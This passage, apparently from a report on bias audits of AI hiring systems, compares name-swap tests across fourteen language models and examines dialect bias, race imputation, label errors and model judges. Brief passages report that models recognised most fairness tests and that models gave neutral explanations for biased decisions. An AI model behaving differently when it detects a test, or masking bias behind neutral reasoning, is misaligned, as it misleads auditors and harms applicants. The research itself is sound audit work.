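GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave both names the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. Those pairs don't show a bias toward either group. In 953 pairs only the White-named applicant got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-named applicant did. The gap in "yes" rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If the names' race made no difference, each of the 1,396 differing pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and about 698 would favour each group. Let b be the number of pairs that favour one group and c the number that favour the other. Then

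χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for using whole numbers. Here the result is 509²/1,396, or about 185.6. By convention, a gap is significant when χ² is above 3.84, the square of the 1.96 used in the z-test.

McNemar's statistic of 185.6 is equivalent to a z-score of 13.6, whereas the z-test for two separate groups would give about 8 for the same data. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it compares each applicant with a twin who applied for the same job with the same history, which removes the effect of differences between jobs and profiles. Because the four pairs for one advertisement are not independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

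### Results for fourteen models

In the table, a positive gap favours White names or men, and a negative gap favours Black names or women.

| Model | "Yes" to White name only | "Yes" to Black name only | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
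| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
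| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names, and the only one that significantly favoured men. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear race gap. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

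Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is larger than the 1.6 points they cite from the Kline experiment. That figure comes from an adjusted comparison within employers, and the experiment's headline gap of 2.1 points is almost the same as the model's. The selection rates were also very different. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91% of applicants, so its gap means that it rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often than White-named ones.

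Most of the gaps are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. No model's race gap would violate it, but Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap would, because the model output "yes" for about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of about 0.79.

Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences split almost evenly (χ² is about 0.5). Some individual names may have helped and others hurt, whatever their race. The model may also have been inconsistent. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Submitting exactly the same application twice would show how many of the differences are noise, though noise can still cause an applicant to be rejected.

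Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal because it first pushed models past equality and later brought them closer to neutral. They compared finished models, so they could not test this explanation, and their 2023 generation includes only one model. Gaebler and colleagues, who ran an earlier test, also suspect post-training but call the cause unclear in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025).

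### Conflicting results from other studies

Another study found different biases in GPT-3.5. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups. They had GPT-3.5 and seven other models, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, summarise each candidate from the résumé and an interview transcript and give a rating from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women above men and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, or changed the jobs' location to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

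In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The model scored Black and White women higher than White men, and Black men lower. In their VoxDev summary, *AI in hiring*, the researchers say they later found the same pattern in other leading models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash among those models.

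GPT-3.5 has favoured White men in one study, women and minorities in another, and women but not Black men in a third. The studies used different jobs, documents and forms of answer, and perhaps different versions of the model, so we can't tell which differences mattered. This inconsistency weakens the case for a simple reversal between generations, because GPT-3.5 is the only model representing 2023. Llama 3.3 70B was also inconsistent, showing no clear race gap in Gao's test but giving lower scores to Black and Asian résumés in *FAIRE* (2025).

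Wilson and Caliskan, at the University of Washington, found the strongest preference for White names. The three embedding models they tested favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These models ranked résumés by how closely the text matched a job description, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot that an employer asks for a decision.

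Adding any name can also change a score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless copy. One version of Claude scored some résumés higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while a version of Gemini scored another résumé lower with each of the three. A test with only two names would miss such shifts because it measures only the difference between the two scores.

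The direction of the bias may depend on whether the model is deciding whom to hire or how much to pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that models were about 14% more likely to hire women than identical men, but that most offered women lower pay. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. The paper draws on a 2024 thesis, so the models are old, such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

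Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap in another set of mostly older models. They made 12 versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave men higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. One of the five was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women in Gao's test of who gets an interview. However, the versions differed in more than the name. The men's contained phrases such as "technical lead" and the women's contained phrases such as "people manager". When the researchers separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the phrases on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only some cases. In those cases, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the phrases accounted for the rest.

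Tests of newer models have mostly found that names alone have little effect. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. In hiring, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher on average on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after correction. The study used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, so it covers a narrow range of cases.

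Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four recent open-weight models using Indian surnames and found no significant difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ widely. For one résumé that lacked two required qualifications, GPT-oss-120b gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. The researchers selected such cases after seeing the results, so they do not show how common large differences are.

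### Dialect and other indirect signals

Applicants also reveal their background in other ways, such as dialect, and a model that treats names equally may still be biased by these signals. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up", then asked the models about the writer without mentioning race.

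All the models were less likely to associate speakers of African American English with jobs, especially prestigious ones. They linked the dialect least with jobs such as professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook and guard. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot explain it.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to later models, using 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The models rated the African American English versions lower on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the gap grew when the models compared the two versions directly. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest preference for Black names in Gao's test. Rating a tweet is not the same as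 choosing an employee, but these opposite results are a good reason not to treat a name test as a general test for racial bias.

Post-training might reduce bias linked to names while increasing bias linked to dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, tended to give lower scores to text in African American English.

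Deleting names does not remove all these signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that nine open-weight models could infer demographic identity from the prose of anonymised résumés. An applicant's college can also suggest race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés. Some listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Changing only the college produced a racial bias in the models' decisions. Race was probably part of the reason, because the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for race, but differences in the colleges' prestige may also have contributed.

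### Whether the system picks the better candidate

A correspondence test compares equally qualified people, so it cannot show whether the system recognises better qualifications. An employer that tossed a coin for every applicant would pass the test, because it would favour neither group on average.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this separately in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job descriptions and had two language models write résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. Because one résumé in each pair had all the other's qualifications and more, the researchers knew which was better. The model under test could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The table gives the share of pairs in which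 it chose the better one. The ranges span the results for résumés written by each of the two models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Llama 3.3 70B had almost no race gap in Gao's test, but here it chose the better candidate in at most half of the closest pairs. When most models erred, they typically declined to choose, but Llama 3.1 8B chose the worse candidate in about two thirds of its errors. On anonymised real résumés from an internet forum, accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average.

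Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates, with names or awards that signalled race and sex. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often overall, though GPT-5 chose the groups at nearly equal rates. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model in the table, selected the groups at unequal rates, so a model can be good at recognising qualifications and still favour a group when candidates are equal.

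If a model shortlists applicants who lack required skills, the fact that it shortlists applicants with different names is also weak evidence of fairness. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the résumé every time.

### Behaviour in a real workflow

A correspondence test can also miss bias that does not depend on the signal the test changes. If a system does not receive applicants' names, swapping them changes nothing, even when a proxy produces a gap between the groups. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns from their real applications made little difference to the gaps in selection rates. An auditor therefore needs to compare the groups' actual outcomes as well.

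The result of a name test can depend on the context given in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found little bias when they used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The models explained these decisions in neutral terms, so reading their written reasoning would not have revealed the bias.

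Results can also depend on the question format, the order of the candidates and whether the model detects that it is being tested. An employer should therefore test the prompt and procedure it will use.

People may then correct a biased recommendation or follow it. In another University of Washington study, 528 participants chose between candidates, either alone or with recommendations from a simulated AI system. They showed little bias when they worked alone, but followed the system's bias when its recommendations were biased. A name test of the model alone cannot predict how much of its bias will reach the final decision.

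### Whether a test can change race alone

Besides race, a name can suggest how educated or wealthy someone's family is, or whether they were born abroad. If a model scores "Lakisha" below "Emily", it may be responding to race, to class or to both. Using many names stops one unusual name from dominating the result, but it does not separate race from class if most of the names on one list also suggest lower income. A tester could separate the two by including names that signal different classes within each race.

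The signal may also be stronger for one group than another. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify applicants' race from full profiles, which named relevant organisations and sometimes a language. The models recognised the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions at least 98.5% of the time but only 8% of the White versions, for which they usually answered that they could not tell. A comparison with these White profiles may therefore measure the effect of stating any identity as well as the effect of race.

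Some critics object to the idea behind the test as well as to how testers carry it out. Under the counterfactual definition of discrimination, a decision discriminates by race if it would have been different for an applicant of another race with everything else the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticised this definition in 2019, and she and the philosopher Lily Hu extended the argument to machine learning in 2020. They argue that race and sex are not traits that one can switch while the rest of a person stays fixed. In their view, being Black in the United States is partly a matter of having a certain place in society, which includes how other people treat Black neighbourhoods, schools and names. If these facts are part of what race is, nobody can change race and hold all of them constant.

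The objection matters in practice because testers must decide which details signal group membership and which are qualifications. Karvonen and Marks treated Morehouse College as a signal of race. Another tester might treat it as a qualification, give both applicants the same college and change only their names. A model that marked down Morehouse graduates would fail the first test but could pass the second. Choosing between the tests requires a view about what makes the treatment wrong, which can't be derived from the test results.

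Defenders reply that a correspondence test does not have to change anyone's race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that researchers can instead study the effect of perceived race, since a name changes what the decision-maker perceives at a definite moment. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment this way. They argue that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has treated people differently in a way that US law forbids, whatever the motive. Testers can also ask a language model to identify a person's race and sex. When Gaebler and colleagues did this, the models' answers in most cases matched the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time.

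The reply is enough to support the claim that a system responds to a signal it should ignore. A difference in names on otherwise identical résumés gives an employer no good reason to prefer one applicant, so a consistent gap needs correcting whether the model is reacting to race, class or a mixture. But the reply does not show that GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points measure the effect of race alone. To estimate that effect, researchers would have to say which of the things a name suggests count as race, and Kohler-Hausmann and Hu say no experiment can answer that question.

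## How bias-checking tools can be biased themselves

An audit, like the decision system it examines, depends on choices. The auditor picks a measure, divides people into groups, finds out or guesses who belongs to each, and treats some set of records as the truth. The auditor may also write test material and run software with default settings. An instrument effect is a difference in the result caused by these choices rather than by the system under test. It can hide a real bias or create the appearance of one.

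### The measure and the categories

If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants, both selection rates are 50% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) uses this example to criticise New York City's audit law, which relies on that ratio. It makes a similar criticism of two well-known software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, which examine a model's outputs. These checks would not lead an auditor to ask why only two women applied.

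In another of their examples, a company has a reputation for not hiring women, so only very well-qualified women apply. The company then makes sure it accepts men and women at equal rates. It is holding women to a higher standard, but comparing selection rates doesn't reveal this. Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose also comparing the applicants with the wider population. This would flag both cases, though it would not show whether the employer was to blame for the shortage of women. Two of the three researchers work at Eticas, which develops auditing software along these lines.

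The result of a bias check depends on the categories as well as the measure. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which describes a method for LinkedIn, cites criticism that the usual set of racial categories is too narrow to pick out groups with distinct problems. Suppose an "Asian" category contains two communities of 500 applicants each, and an employer selects 60% of one and 30% of the other. The category's selection rate is 45%. If the rate for White applicants is 50%, the impact ratio is 0.9 and the employer passes the four-fifths rule, although the ratio for the second community is only 0.6. Pooling the pymetrics positions hid adverse impact in the same way.

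*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on 35 interviews with people involved in fair lending in the United States. It found that lenders had a baseline of anti-discrimination practices that most other industries lack, but their methods of testing for discrimination varied widely. The same set of loan decisions could therefore pass at one bank and fail at another.

### Audits that use faulty labels

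Faulty labels can hide a low true positive rate, as when managers underrated 100 capable people in group B. To compare the effect on other measures, suppose the running example has a larger error, with 200 of the 800 people in B labelled unqualified actually being qualified. Suppose also that the system selected 5% of these 200 and 5% of the other 600.

| Group B | According to the labels | In fact |
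|---|---:|---:|
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 160 | 170 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 42.5% |
| False positive rate | 40/800 = 5% | 30/600 = 5% |
| Precision | 160/200 = 80% | 170/200 = 85% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |

The auditor still reports a true positive rate of 80% for both groups, although a qualified person in B is about half as likely to be selected as one in A. The reported false positive rate is correct in this example only because the system selected the mislabelled people exactly as often as the unqualified ones.

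Faulty labels do not affect the selection rate, because it is calculated without them. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) proves that if developers adjust thresholds to equalise selection rates across groups on data with faulty labels, those thresholds also equalise the rates on correct data. Thresholds that equalise true positive rates on the faulty data may not do so on correct data. This robustness to faulty labels is a reason to include selection rates in any audit, although they do not take into account whether anyone is qualified.

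Label errors do the most damage when they are more common in one group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) considers a model trained only on faulty labels. Measured against those labels, its true and false positive rates are the same for both groups. If labels are wrong equally often in both groups, its actual true positive rates are also equal. Otherwise, the model can appear fair even though its actual rates differ between the groups.

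Correcting biased labels can make a system look less fair. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalyses the COMPAS data on the assumption that white defendants reoffended as often as the records show Black defendants did, but that some of the white defendants' offences went unrecorded. Under most versions of this assumption, the gaps in error rates were larger than in the original data, even though equal base rates remove the mathematical obstacle to equal error rates. An auditor who knows that the labels are wrong therefore does not yet know whether the audit overstates or understates the gaps.

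### Guessing who belongs to which group

Auditors who lack data on people's race sometimes guess it. They often have little choice in lending, because US law generally bars lenders from collecting this data except for mortgages.

Suppose an auditor guesses which group each of the 2,000 applicants in the running example belongs to, and gets 20% of each group wrong at random. The 1,000 people whom the auditor assigns to A are then 800 members of A, of whom the system selected 400, and 200 members of B, of whom it selected 40. Their selection rate is 44%, while the true rate for A is 50%. By the same calculation, B's rate appears to be 26% instead of 20%. The apparent gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, and the impact ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.59.

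Random errors in assigning people to groups shrink the measured gap in selection rates, especially when one group is small. If a system selects 50% of 900 applicants from group A and 20% of 100 from group B, and an auditor assigns 20% of each group to the wrong one, the auditor's "group B" will contain 180 people from A and only 80 from B. The selection rates will appear to be 49% and 41%, an impact ratio of 0.83. The system will pass the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, although the true ratio is 0.4.

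The usual method of guessing race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It needs tables of surnames by race that few other countries have, as *ℓBISG* (2026) points out. The method combines two census figures, the racial make-up of people with a given surname and the share of each racial group that lives in a given place:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

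For example, suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that 3 in every 10,000 Black people live in a particular district, compared with 1 in every 10,000 White people. The method gives a resident with that surname a 75% chance of being Black, because the surname is evenly split and Black people are three times as likely as White people to live there. If the same person moved to a district where those rates were reversed, the estimate would fall to 25%.

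BISG infers ethnicity partly from neighbourhood, so its errors vary by neighbourhood. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2023) found that it is most likely to misclassify members of minorities as white if they live in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. BISG also relies on faulty census data. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many minority surnames because they are rare.

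### How wrong guesses distort measured gaps

*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, understated the racial gap in small-business loan approvals by almost half. The researchers collected LinkedIn photographs of about 12,000 people who had applied for loans through an online marketplace. They trained a model to classify the people in the photographs as Black or not, then checked its output by hand. With BISG, lenders appeared to approve Black applicants 1.3 percentage points less often than others. With the photographs, the gap was 2.3 points.

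In a separate set of about 28,000 borrowers who reported their own race, classifications from photographs matched those reports more closely (a correlation of 0.87) than BISG did (0.52). BISG also tended to make banks and other conventional lenders look fairer than they were, and online lenders less fair, so a regulator comparing lenders could investigate the wrong ones. Anyone who knows how an audit works can also game it by improving the measured figure for a group without treating that group any better.

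Guessed race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters and matched each voter to the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. A version of BISG that also uses first names classified only 65% of the Black voters as Black and 32% as White. The 73.9% that the paper reports as the method's accuracy for Black voters is actually the share of people classified as Black who were Black.

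Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters, based on self-reported race. When race was guessed, the measured gap rose to $3.42. It would have fallen to $1.71 if the errors in guessing had been unrelated to premiums. The method tends to assign people to whichever group dominates their area, so its "Black" group is partly a group of people who live in Black neighbourhoods. This may be an extreme case, because the premiums in the data vary only by ZIP code, age and sex. Still, it shows that an audit with guessed race can overstate a problem, not just understate it.

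Guesses based on surnames can also be wrong for women who take their husband's surname, as most married women in the United States do. The method treats a Hispanic woman who takes her White husband's surname as if she had been born with it. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared the method's guesses with self-reported race in the voter files of six states. The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but only 79.0% of Hispanic women.

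North Carolina's old voter files record women's surnames from before they changed them. For Hispanic women who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race, the method was right 10.9% of the time with the current surname and 50.6% with the earlier one. For such Asian women, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 40.1%. For women whose partner was of the same race, the earlier surname gave slightly less accurate results than the current one. The married name, rather than something else about these women, therefore probably caused most of the additional errors.

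Dasanaike also derives a formula for the effect on a group's average. Let m be the share of women in the group who have the surname of a husband from another group. Let a₁ be the average probability that the method gives these women of belonging to their own group, and a₂ the corresponding probability for the group's other women. Let δ be the average outcome for the other women minus the average outcome for the women with such surnames. Leaving aside women from other groups whom the method wrongly includes,

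bias = m(1 − m)(a₂ − a₁) / [m × a₁ + (1 − m) × a₂] × δ

Suppose 13% of a group's female applicants have such surnames, and the method gives them a 10% chance of belonging to the group, compared with 60% for the other women. The employer selects 60% of the women with such surnames and 40% of the others, so δ is −20 points. The formula gives a bias of −2.1 points, so the auditor estimates a selection rate of 40.5% when the real one is 42.6%. An error of that size would matter little in the running example, but it is as large as many of the gaps auditors look for.

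Statistical corrections help only if their assumptions hold. BIRDiE, a popular correction, assumes that surname has no relation to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Women who marry outside their group and take their husband's name tend to vote differently from other women in the group, which breaks this assumption. The correction therefore nearly doubled the apparent difference in party preference between Asian men and women in Dasanaike's data. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that BISG understated racial gaps and that the correction then overstated them, although this test left geography out of the outcome model.

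### The form of the question

In a name test, the auditor knows which group each applicant is meant to represent, but the result may still depend on how the auditor asks for a decision. Earlier in 2026, Martin Lukk reported that language models deciding on charitable aid favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

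The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models, the three already mentioned plus Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. In each domain they combined 12 profiles with 40 names and asked for decisions in three forms: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, and a ranking of four applications with ties allowed. Some rankings contained the same application under four names. In others the applications differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. This made the purpose of the test harder to spot.

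The 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in the three domains and three forms. None was significant after correction, and the reversal did not appear. But a null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect. It could for hiring, where the researchers added more rankings and could then rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. Lukk's largest ranking penalty was 0.067 places, for Asian names.

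In rankings, the study could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 places for lending and 0.232 for triage, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could exist in either domain. A small advantage for Black names is also possible in hiring ratings, where the estimate was 0.05 points. This is roughly half of what Lukk found for aid, and its uncorrected 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092 just excludes zero.

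The order in which applications were listed had a larger estimated effect than any demographic signal. The application listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. An auditor who always listed the White-named applicant first could therefore mistake a preference for the application listed first for a preference for White names.

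However, the 95% interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so it is unclear which is larger. The paper's title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, claims more than this evidence supports. It also fits poorly with the main result, because the verdict was the same for ratings, rankings and yes-or-no decisions. Rewording the instructions made no detectable difference either.

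The models usually recognised the plainest tests. When the researchers showed them requests to rank one application under four names and asked what each request was for, they described 89% of the requests as tests of fairness or bias. They also ranked the four candidates equally every time. A tie is the right answer for equally good applications, and the models also gave ties when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. They also don't show how a model would treat the same names when it did not suspect a test.

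Even the question about whether the models recognized a test's purpose biased the results, because listing possible purposes suggested the answer. When given a list, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 74% of a control set that contained no racial or sexual contrast. When they answered in their own words, the figure was 5%.

Vohra and Ravikiran found another fault in their own work. Under one rewording of the instructions, Black names appeared to lower scores by 0.32 points, but the schedule for this part of the study had assigned Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, as a correspondence test is meant to do, the difference fell to about 0.01.

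### Filters that mistake dialect for abuse

An auditor checking whether a chatbot insults some groups more than others cannot read millions of replies, and may use a second model to score them, like the ones platforms use to decide which posts to remove. If the scoring model is biased, the auditor may blame the chatbot for that bias or miss harm the chatbot causes.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, trace the evidence to 2018, when Dixon and colleagues showed that detectors could learn to treat the names of identity groups as signs of abuse because those names were so common in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the tweets. Annotators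 were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. In 2021, another team found that a widely used service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, probably because it read friendly mock insults as real ones.

Bias persists in tools still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a popular open toxicity model and found that it gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English.

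Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found that current filters can wrongly flag more harmless requests in dialect or miss more harmful ones. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image requests in five dialects of English and ran both the originals and the rewrites through three filters. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged almost no harmless requests in standard English. It caught 30.0% of the harmful requests in standard English, but only 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

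The researchers tested whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text by adding typing errors to the standard requests. These errors changed the requests as much as the dialect had, by a numerical measure of similarity, but did not have the same effect. The researchers also translated the dialect versions back into standard English and found that the meaning had barely changed. The translation is a good check on meaning, but it does not show that speakers of these dialects would write as GPT-5.4 did.

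An audit that counts only false positives can get the ranking of groups backwards. Suppose a filter cannot process a language and flags nothing written in it. Its false positive rate in that language is 0%, but users get no protection from abuse. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that a language a system handles badly can look the most fairly treated if the auditor reports only false positives. They also warn that the gap between the best-served and worst-served language is misleading when samples are small. With eleven languages, some will score better than others by chance, so the gap will be above zero even if the system serves them all equally well.

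### Language models as judges of bias

Researchers now often ask a language model whether another model's answer is biased. Some have found that these model judges agree closely with people. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compared a Claude model's labels with human labels for 720 answers about hiring, housing, criminal justice and other areas. The labels, which recorded whether an answer favoured a privileged group, a marginalised group or neither, matched in 98.8% of cases. One of the paper's authors assigned all the human labels, knowing what the study was meant to show but not how the model had labelled the answers.

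In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two people checked 150 answers for stereotypes, and the AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. When the judge assessed 200 answers a second time, it changed its verdict on stereotyping for 12 of them.

Model judges agree less with people when they have to rate how harmful something is. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 models and a panel of people rate 1,580 stereotypes on a five-point scale, and the models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the panel's. The models tended to overrate the harm of stereotypes about the traits best known for being covered by discrimination law. They underrated the harm of those about income, education, age, religion, immigration status and political views, by 0.13 to 0.31 points. An auditor who relied on such a judge could miss bias against poor people even while finding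 plenty of racial bias.

A judge may also respond to things that should not affect its verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 such influences, including an answer's length, its position and references to gender or race, and found that even strong judges were vulnerable to several of them. The models it names are no longer current. Reward models tend to mark down African American English, and *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that they also judge it less accurately, matching human preferences about four percentage points less often than they do for mainstream English.

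Agreement with human annotators is an imperfect standard, because people disagree in ways that depend on who they are. In a 2022 study that Sabadin and colleagues describe, annotators who held more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A model judge that matched these annotators perfectly would reproduce their prejudice. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) therefore compares model judges with the spread of opinion within each demographic group, instead of with one supposedly correct answer. It finds biases both when the judges have no instructions about identity and when researchers ask them to answer as members of a particular group.

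### What fairness toolkits leave out

Many developers audit their systems with a fairness toolkit, a software package or guide with ready-made measures and methods. Toolkits make checks much easier, but their defaults can determine what developers check. For example, software that estimates race can count each person in the most likely group or split the person across groups according to the probabilities. Xin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that arbitrary settings like this can greatly change the estimated gap between groups.

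Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners while they worked through a modelling task, to see how toolkits affect developers. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, two popular toolkits. The other ten did one task, took a tutorial on a toolkit and then did a second task.

The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness measures and more likely to use them. But they did not make participants think more about concerns that the measures leave out, such as whether the system should be built at all, whether its data invade people's privacy or how the people who label the data are paid. Some participants treated the measures as a formality. Training, personal background and employers' incentives also shaped what people did, so better software alone would not solve the problem. The participants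 were volunteers, and interviews cannot show how common each habit is. Earlier studies that Balayn and colleagues cite found a more direct distortion, in which developers redefined their task to fit the tool.

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examined 27 toolkits, including both software and written guides. Most presented ethics as technical work for individual developers. Many recommended involving the people a system affects, but few explained how to do so or what to do if a manager objects. A developer who finds a low impact ratio a week before a product launch may need that advice more than another way to measure bias.

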